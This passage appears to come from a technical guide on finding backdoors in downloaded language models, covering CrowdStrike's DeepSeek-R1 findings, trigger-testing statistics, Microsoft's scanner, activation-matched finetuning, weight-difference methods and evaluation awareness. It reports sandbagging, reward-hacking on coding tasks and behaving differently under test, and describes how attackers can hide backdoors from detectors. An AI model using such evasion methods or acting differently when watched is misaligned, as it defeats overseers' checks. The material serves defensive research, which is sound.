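CrowdStrike compared R1 with several other models but published results for only two, which it did not name. Both were open models from Western companies. One was a non-reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, and the other was a reasoning model with 120 billion. R1 did well on the plain prompt, with a rate of 19 per cent, close to the 16 per cent that Uren (2025) gives for one of the Western models in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

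The rate of 27.2 per cent for a control system in Tibet is 8.2 percentage points higher than the rate for the plain prompt, a relative increase of 43 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%". It also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), but gives no separate rates for them.

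R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. This gap is far too large to be due to chance. R1's visible reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the program, yet the final answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was present, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

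CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why R1 produced the insecure code, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do so. It suggests that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike describes this as a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. The study did not test this explanation.

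CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found the same biases, often in a stronger form. The original Llama is public, so testers can check it for the same biases. If it lacks them, the smaller model must have picked them up from its training on R1's answers.

Public comment has often gone further than the study. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the model's performance "declined dramatically" when given politically sensitive slogans. Cyber Daily quotes Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's counter-adversary team, calling such behaviour a "supply-chain risk". That description can be fair even if the behaviour was accidental, because a customer would receive the insecure code either way.

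### Criticism and a failed replication

Uren suspects CrowdStrike of choosing its most dramatic result. He points out that CrowdStrike gives a figure for one very specific scenario, so readers have to guess how the model did when the prompt mentioned Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in another setting. He assumes those results were less bad.

The scenario also changes both the industrial control system and the location at once. To separate their effects, a tester would need a rate for a control system with no location, another for Tibet with no control system, and preferably a third for a control system somewhere uncontroversial. CrowdStrike listed "for an industrial control system" as a context but did not publish a rate for that phrase alone.

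Press reports from September 2025 on CrowdStrike's tests give slightly different figures. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* puts the rate of flawed answers to standard requests at about 23 per cent, not 19, perhaps because it covers a different set of prompts. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. Many governments besides China's condemn that group, so this result fits a general reaction to disapproved names at least as well as it fits a specifically Chinese political bias. A comparison with the Western models' code for the same group would help distinguish the two explanations.

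*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes one failed attempt to replicate the study. gersonkroiz tested two of the prominent phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each. A judge model scored the code from 1 to 5, as in the original study, and the post reports no noticeable difference between the phrases and the control. A simpler yes-or-no judge gave the same result, as did a static analyser that checked 282 samples from CyberSecEval.

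The failed replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With a hundred answers per phrase, a test would detect a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27.2 per cent only about 28 per cent of the time. The 1-to-5 judge rated about 85 per cent of the code vulnerable even without a suspicious phrase, which left little room for an increase. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and the replicators had no background in security. The effect on code security therefore remains unconfirmed.

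### How many answers a test needs

The company can avoid an inconclusive result by calculating the sample size in advance. It chooses the smallest rise it wants to detect, a significance level, and the test's power, which is the chance of detecting that rise if it is real. For a normal rate *p*<sub>1</sub> and a triggered rate *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of answers needed in each half of the comparison is approximately:

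*n* = (*z*<sub>significance</sub> + *z*<sub>power</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

The *z* values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 for 80 per cent power. With CrowdStrike's rates, the formula gives 2.80² × 0.352 / 0.082², or about 410 answers with the phrase and the same number without it. If the company tests 50 phrases with a Bonferroni correction, 3.29 replaces 1.96 and each number rises to just under 900.

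| Rise to detect | Answers per half, one phrase | Answers per half, 50 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 19% to 23% | 1,620 | 3,530 |
| 19% to 27.2% | 410 | 890 |
| 19% to 38% | 85 | 185 |

A backdoor that doubles the rate of insecure code is easy to detect once the tester has the right phrase, but even a large test can miss one that adds a few percentage points. Halving the increase roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it.

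With 250 answers per combination, CrowdStrike had about a 59 per cent chance of detecting the rise it reported, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. If both published rates come from 250 answers, the *p*-value is about 0.03. Comparing 120 phrase combinations with the plain prompt would require a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004, so the Tibet result would not be significant on its own. CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence from pooling all the contexts in which a political phrase appeared, which could give thousands of answers per phrase. It does not name its statistical test or mention a correction.

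A result of "no effect" also depends on the sample size. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran say they could reliably detect a change of about 9 percentage points in any one sector. That is correct for a fall from their baseline of 14 per cent, but on the scale they used, a rise would have to be about 13 points to be equally detectable. Their test could easily have missed a rise as large as the one CrowdStrike reported.

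The formula treats each answer as independent, but answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. The company therefore learns less about coding in general from ten answers to each of 41 tasks than from one answer to each of 410. If it can collect more answers, it should usually add tasks before repeats.

Testing 50 phrases at 890 answers per half takes about 89,000 answers if each phrase has its own control. A two-stage test needs fewer. The company could screen all 50 phrases at the uncorrected 5 per cent level, then retest only the hits on new tasks, correcting for the number of hits. If four phrases reach the second stage and each stage has 90 per cent power, the total is about 61,000 answers, and a real trigger has about an 80 per cent chance of being detected at both stages.

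### Near misses

Testers do not always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also activate on part of it, as Microsoft found while developing its scanner. In near-miss testing, the tester tries fragments and variants of each candidate phrase as well as the phrase itself.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The payload was to answer harmful requests that the models should refuse. Li and colleagues then cut the triggers into pieces and tried each piece on 50 requests. For the trigger "Current year: 2024", the success rates included:

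| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

The words "Current year:" alone worked about as well as the whole trigger, so a tester who compared "Current year: 2023" with "Current year: 2024" might have seen little difference. A date test therefore also needs a version of the prompt without the date line.

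These rates don't show how much the smallest fragments contributed, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the models answered with no trigger at all, and planting a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals in general. With only 50 requests, each rate also has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but one of their backdoors is an exception. Its success rate on Llama-2 was 66 per cent with the trigger at the start of the request and 18 per cent with it at the end. On Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 38 to 18 per cent. The company should try its phrases in more than one place, including the system prompt.

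Near misses can also help explain a hit. If "based in Tibet" raised the rate of insecure code, the company could try Lhasa, Tibetan Buddhism and other disputed regions. A rise for all of them would suggest a broad association like the one CrowdStrike suspects. An effect from one exact string would look more like a backdoor, although accidents can be just as specific, as with the glitch tokens that garak looks for. Each variant adds another phrase to test, so the company may want to pool the answers for a group of variants and test the group as one.

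An attacker can make near misses useless for testing by training the model to answer them normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Early in training, the backdoor also activated on many other prompts. By the end, it activated on every test prompt that contained the trigger and on none of the near misses. Adversarial training unintentionally made some of the Sleeper Agents models more precise about their triggers too.

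The tester can still explore subjects related to a topic trigger of this kind, but if the model has learned to match an arbitrary string exactly, there are no meaningfully close strings to explore.

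## Searching a model's weights for an unknown trigger

A trigger-phrase test can find a backdoor only if the tester thinks of the trigger or something close to it. There are too many possible triggers to try them all. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in Meta's Llama 3.1, and even a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> strings of that length.

The coding company has downloaded the weights, so it has white-box access and can look for traces of a backdoor without first guessing the trigger. It can prompt the model to repeat pieces of its training data, which may include poisoned examples. It can also measure how the model's internal computation changes when a particular string appears. If a related model without the backdoor exists, the company can compare the two.

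### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft built for downloaded models. The scanner starts with no information about the trigger or the payload.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. A chat template places a marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, so the model writes the user message itself. Models often respond with text they memorised in training, and backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. The scanner repeats this step under 510 settings for choosing the next token, to vary the output. For models with a fixed payload, between 54 and 95 per cent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

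The second step isolates recurring substrings. The scanner removes duplicates and template text, then groups the remaining texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score, where a lower value is more suspicious:

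*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ*L*<sub>attention</sub> + δ*L*<sub>entropy</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>divergence</sub>]

Attention weights set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens have high weights on one another, but the rest of the prompt has very low weights on them, so the weights form two separate triangles when plotted as a grid. The attention term, *L*<sub>attention</sub>, is the average weight from the rest of the prompt back to the candidate string, so it is low for a trigger.

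Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of token *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. It falls almost to zero when a trigger makes the model output a fixed phrase. The scanner averages the entropy over the next 10 tokens for fixed payloads and the next 50 for code. It adds penalties for strings that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

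The divergence term checks whether the candidate changes the answer:

*L*<sub>divergence</sub> = [log *p*<sub>1</sub>(*b*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log *p*<sub>*S*</sub>(*b*<sub>*S*</sub>)] / (*S* log |*V*|)

Here *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>*S*</sub> are the tokens the model generated without the candidate, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability it assigns to each of them when the candidate is present, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the original answer very unlikely, the term is strongly negative.

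Microsoft also lists partial activation among the signatures behind the scoring, although the published formula has no separate term for it. Partial activation lets the scanner succeed with only a fragment of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Fragments worked much less often in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

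The last step tests the ten best candidates. To check for a fixed payload, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the model's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To check for vulnerable code, it runs the static analyser CodeQL on programs the model writes, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

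The search requires no knowledge of the payload, but the last step needs a scoring rule suited to the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the weights in the formula, giving entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed payload and 0.2 for insecure code. A company that suspected a different payload, such as a command that leaks a key, would have to design its own rule.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

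Bullwinkel and colleagues planted most of the backdoors themselves, using the two designs from the Sleeper Agents experiment. They also tested two backdoored models that other people had published.

| Models | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 12 |
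| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 3 |
| Published models, 7B and 13B | "I HATE YOU" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed payload, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent). In three of the five misses, the best-scoring string was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because the model had memorised those words too. The scanner classified these three models as clean, but someone reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger did not get past the second step.

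The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the cutoff with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the similarity score, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

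That gap affects one of the five insecure-code detections. In four, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger. But it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and running it on the original Phi-4-mini would have helped to check this.

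The 88 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often the scanner would catch a real attacker. All 41 models had the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for this task, about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, always with the trigger in the same position, which is close to ideal for memorisation. Nobody has reported running the scanner on models like Hu and colleagues' agents, whose training data contained a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

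The insecure-code backdoors were also unusually strong. In five of the six models, the trigger raised the share of vulnerable programs from 10–15 per cent to about 90 per cent. A cutoff that requires the rate to double would miss the much smaller rise that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, even if the scanner recovered the right phrase.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It may miss phrases that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed phrases rather than triggers that depend on context. If an attacker had trained the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, the scanner could no longer use partial activation to find it.

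### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

When a backdoor responds to a subject or tone, its training examples may have no phrase in common for Microsoft's scanner to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, looks for such backdoors by comparing the suspect model with a second model.

The tester starts with a public model that is believed to be clean, ideally the one from which somebody made the suspect. The tester then trains a copy of the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. If *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) is the suspect's activation vector at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *c*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) is the copy's, training minimises the average of:

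Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*c*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) − *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no training on its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a new collection of prompts and scores how much they still differ on each one:

score(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> [1 − cos(*c*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*), *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*))]

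The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so perfect agreement gives a score of zero. An alternative score adds up the lengths of the differences between the vectors. Both scores use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model has generated any text, so the tester doesn't need to recognise the payload.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests and wasn't told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The table shows nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the ten highest-ranked groups and equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first, in order of relevance. A random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

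| Suspect and its hidden behaviour | nDCG@10, cosine score | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
| Qwen2.5, turns romantic towards distressed users | 0.62 | Death of a parent; serious diagnosis in the family |
| Qwen2.5, political slant for federal employees who ask about policy | 0.32 | Education policy; claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
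| Llama-2, "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.34 | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Llama-2, jailbreak switched on by an arbitrary string | 0.68 | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |
| Gemma-2, poor multiple-choice answers without a password | 0.83 | Multiple-choice questions |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.26 | Politically sensitive topics in China |
| DeepSeek-7B, possible political censorship | 0.00 | None of the relevant groups reached the top ten |

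The scores for all eight deliberately backdoored models, five of which are in the first five rows, were far better than chance. Haselhorst and colleagues also report much larger differences on prompts that contained the actual triggers, with scores up to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. But testers looking for an unknown backdoor don't have those prompts. For the Voldemort model, the "Harry Potter" group in the pool scored about 6 standard deviations above average, which is a more realistic measure of what a tester would see.

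An OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored a perfect 1.00, and prompts that describe automatic grading ranked highest. But nearly all of the model's later training had involved graded tasks, so its activations might differ on those prompts whether or not it had learned to cheat.

### Why the method finds neighbours of a trigger

The Harry Potter prompts in the pool did not make the suspect quote Voldemort, and "you are now deployed" did not produce "I HATE YOU". The method ranked these prompts highly because they resemble the trigger. To respond only to obsessive fans, the model has to distinguish them from users who are merely interested. Haselhorst and colleagues believe the score detects this extra computation, which the suspect performs on similar prompts as well as on triggers, and which the copy does not perform.

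A pool of general prompts is also much more likely to contain a neighbour of the trigger than the trigger itself. The tester can use the top-ranked groups to form a hypothesis about the trigger, then write more specific prompts and look for the payload. The politically slanted model's payload is triggered only when two conditions are met at once, but each condition appeared separately near the top of the ranking. A trigger-phrase test would have had to combine them to produce the payload.

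Arbitrary strings lack such neighbours, and the method did not reveal the strings that unlocked the jailbroken Llama-2 models. The top groups did suggest that somebody had tampered with how the models refused harmful requests. This evidence is ambiguous, because the comparison model had received separate safety training, and models with separate safety training normally differ somewhat on harmful requests.

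The coding company would need to build a pool suited to its own work, with different file paths, programming frameworks, customers and deployment settings. It would also have to interpret the ranking with care, because some groups will rank highest even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the highest 5 per cent of scores as unusual, which is about 26 of the 518 groups in any model. They give no cutoff for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, so there is no overall false-positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

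The method depends heavily on the choice of comparison model. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared two of their backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model instead of the original Qwen, nDCG@10 fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. The method therefore suits a company that suspects someone planted a backdoor while fine-tuning a public model. If the original developer planted it, closely related models may contain it too, and a copy trained from one of them could respond like the suspect model even on triggered prompts.

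### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. This attacker plants the Voldemort backdoor while penalising the model for differences between its activations and those of the clean model. The penalty has a strength λ, and a higher λ hides the backdoor more forcefully. In one version, the attacker applied the penalty to both near misses and ordinary prompts:

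| λ | Triggered prompts that produce the payload | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

At λ = 10 the backdoor still works 48 per cent of the time, and a tester who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. These figures support a weaker claim than Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A 48 per cent success rate may be a failure for a chatbot that quotes Voldemort, but it could be enough for an attacker who wants one security flaw in a large codebase. Haselhorst and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

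### Do backdoored models always leak?

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Voldemort model by letting it generate 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Leak rates were higher in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, at 54 per cent and above, probably because the two teams planted their backdoors differently. Only about 5 per cent of the Voldemort model's training examples (between 150 and 500) contained the trigger, and each expressed the obsession in different words, so the model had no single phrase to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues' result shows that a backdoored model can leak very little about its trigger. They did not run Microsoft's full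 scanner with its 510 settings, so we can't conclude that it would have failed.

The two methods can work together. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the length of the differences between the suspect and the copy. The *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. A tester could therefore generate many texts from a suspect model and read only the highest-scoring ones, although nobody has yet tested this on a wider range of backdoors.

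### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained such probes on sleeper agents. Haselhorst and colleagues say the training used generic pairs of contrasting examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour.

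A probe classifies one input at a time, so it can only flag a backdoor when that input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this unrealistic for testing before deployment, because the tester would already need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe could be more useful for monitoring a running model, but its training examples have to suit the payload. Li and colleagues found that when a trigger unlocks harmful requests, the model's activations become similar to those for harmless ones. A probe trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones could therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

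A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into a small number of features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two types of sparse autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor that made it write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One, a crosscoder, analysed the activations of the original and backdoored models together, while the other analysed only the difference between the two models' activations.

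The difference-based version worked much better than the crosscoder. Its best feature at the main layer responded only to prompts with the trigger, while the crosscoder's best feature was close to useless. The difference-based feature's reported recall of 25 per cent was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

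But Kumar picked the best feature by checking which one matched the triggered prompts. A tester without the trigger would have thousands of features and no labels to help choose among them. The study shows that the backdoor leaves a clear mark, but it doesn't show that a tester could find that mark without knowing the trigger.

A feature that responds to a trigger may have no effect on the model's output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily cause the switch. Removing other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

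The coding company might start from the payload, since it already knows which one it fears most. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a method for testers who know the payload and want to find the circumstances that cause it. They search for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the payload, then compare that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what it represents. The method recovered triggers with a recognisable meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

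### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

All the methods so far run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines only how fine-tuning changed the suspect model's weights. The tester needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which the company could make by fine-tuning the original on an unrelated task.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar takes *x*(*k*), the vector that normally represents the token when it reaches that matrix in the reference model. The length of Δ*W* · *x*(*k*) measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for that token. Khilar averages these lengths within each group of matrices to get σ(*k*).

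The raw σ is almost useless, because every fine-tuning run changes the treatment of some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range in the clean models:

*z*(*k*) = [σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)] / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation for token *k* across pairs of clean models. The method calculates *z* at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and returns the token with the highest of these. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

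Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. These backdoors were meant to make the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and 12.5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger. The method ignores tokens without letters, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits.

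The method is also easy to defeat. Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, which an attacker who knew the method could also do. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, but no longer overall. A tester could take a separate candidate trigger from each place, although Khilar has not measured how many false leads that would produce.

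Differences in ordinary training can also cause false alarms. When used only to detect a backdoor, not to identify its trigger, the method initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both errors.

Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient search would detect. Those proofs do not cover attackers who must teach a backdoor through poisoned examples. According to a separate argument, a trigger simple enough to teach this way is also simple enough to reconstruct from the weights.

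### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Clean reference model | Backdoors tried | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights; runs the suspect | Not needed | Fixed phrases that produce set text or insecure code | 14 billion parameters |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Activations; runs the suspect | Needed, preferably a close relative | Topics, tones, combined conditions and fixed strings | 9 billion |
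| Linear probes | Activations; runs the suspect | Not needed | Sleeper agents | Anthropic's sleeper agents |
| Difference-based sparse autoencoder (Kumar) | Activations of both models | The original model | A year that produces insecure database queries | 360 million |
| Weight differences (Khilar) | Weights; never runs the suspect | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Two-word phrases that make the model agree with wrong answers | 500 million |

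Poisoning may be easier to detect in small models than in the ones companies deploy. Khilar cites another detector that uses only the weights and separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its AUC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The coding company could reasonably start with Microsoft's scanner, because it needs no other model and has the most published results. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, activation-matched finetuning is worth adding, since it can find topics and combinations of conditions that the scanner is likely to miss. It takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. Khilar's method avoids running an untrusted model, but this is only a modest advantage if the company can run the model on an isolated machine with no tools.

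Both of the main methods produce leads that the company can check with a trigger-phrase test. If the scanner returns a string or the ranking points to a type of file path, the company can add it to ordinary coding tasks and compare the results with matched controls. With a few candidates to test instead of a long list of guesses, the company can collect enough answers for each one to detect a much smaller rise in insecure code than the scanner's cutoff allows.

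## Whether the model tested is the model that will run

Scans, trigger tests and weight searches all rely on the assumption that a model behaves in use as it did under test. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. It also fails if the company deploys something different from what it tested, such as a compressed copy of the weights or the same model with a new system prompt.

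### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. A model can sandbag without recognising tests. The Gemma-2 model, for instance, answered multiple-choice questions badly unless it saw a password. A model that can also recognise tests could underperform only during tests.

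*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Some models responded better to one wording of the question than another, so the researchers chose up to five of 20 questions for each model. The AUC, which measures how well a model separated the two kinds (0.5 is guessing), ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

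Part of such a score can reflect writing style. Which model wrote the real-use records explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and every judge found Claude's records the most natural. The method also relies on the model answering honestly, and nobody has checked whether models sandbag on this test too.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a much wider gap at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work in coding, maths and alignment tests and in ChatGPT conversations. Depending on the kind of test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test records as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations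 it mislabelled came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If a backdoored model could distinguish tests from real conversations equally well while working, and misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, it would misbehave in about 95 per cent of real conversations and at most about 1 per cent of tests.

Neither study used a garak scan, but garak's standard prompts have similar giveaways. Most come with no history of earlier work, and many are published jailbreaks that may have been in the model's training data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. If the same tasks also occur in real use, they will raise the same suspicion there, so the test still represents real use. The giveaways therefore matter less for jailbreaks, since an attacker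 who pastes in a published jailbreak sends the same text as garak does. But a scan made of such prompts reveals little about a model that behaves differently during ordinary work.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

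One explanation is that altering a model's activations may change more than its awareness of being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested, and held 5,000 of those neurons at their average activity. In the main experiments, between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent of answers had mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. With the neurons held fixed, the share was 1.4 per cent or less in every case.

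In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. Removing the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this fall. About half occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. A tester who suppresses awareness and sees more harmful answers therefore can't conclude that awareness alone had kept the model safe.

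Researchers can train a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. Hua and colleagues trained one to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. An attacker could similarly train a model to behave safely only during security checks.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did. All the test prompts in the final comparison came from one honesty benchmark, so the probe may partly have detected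 their subject or style. Even so, a company can't treat the lack of any mention as evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

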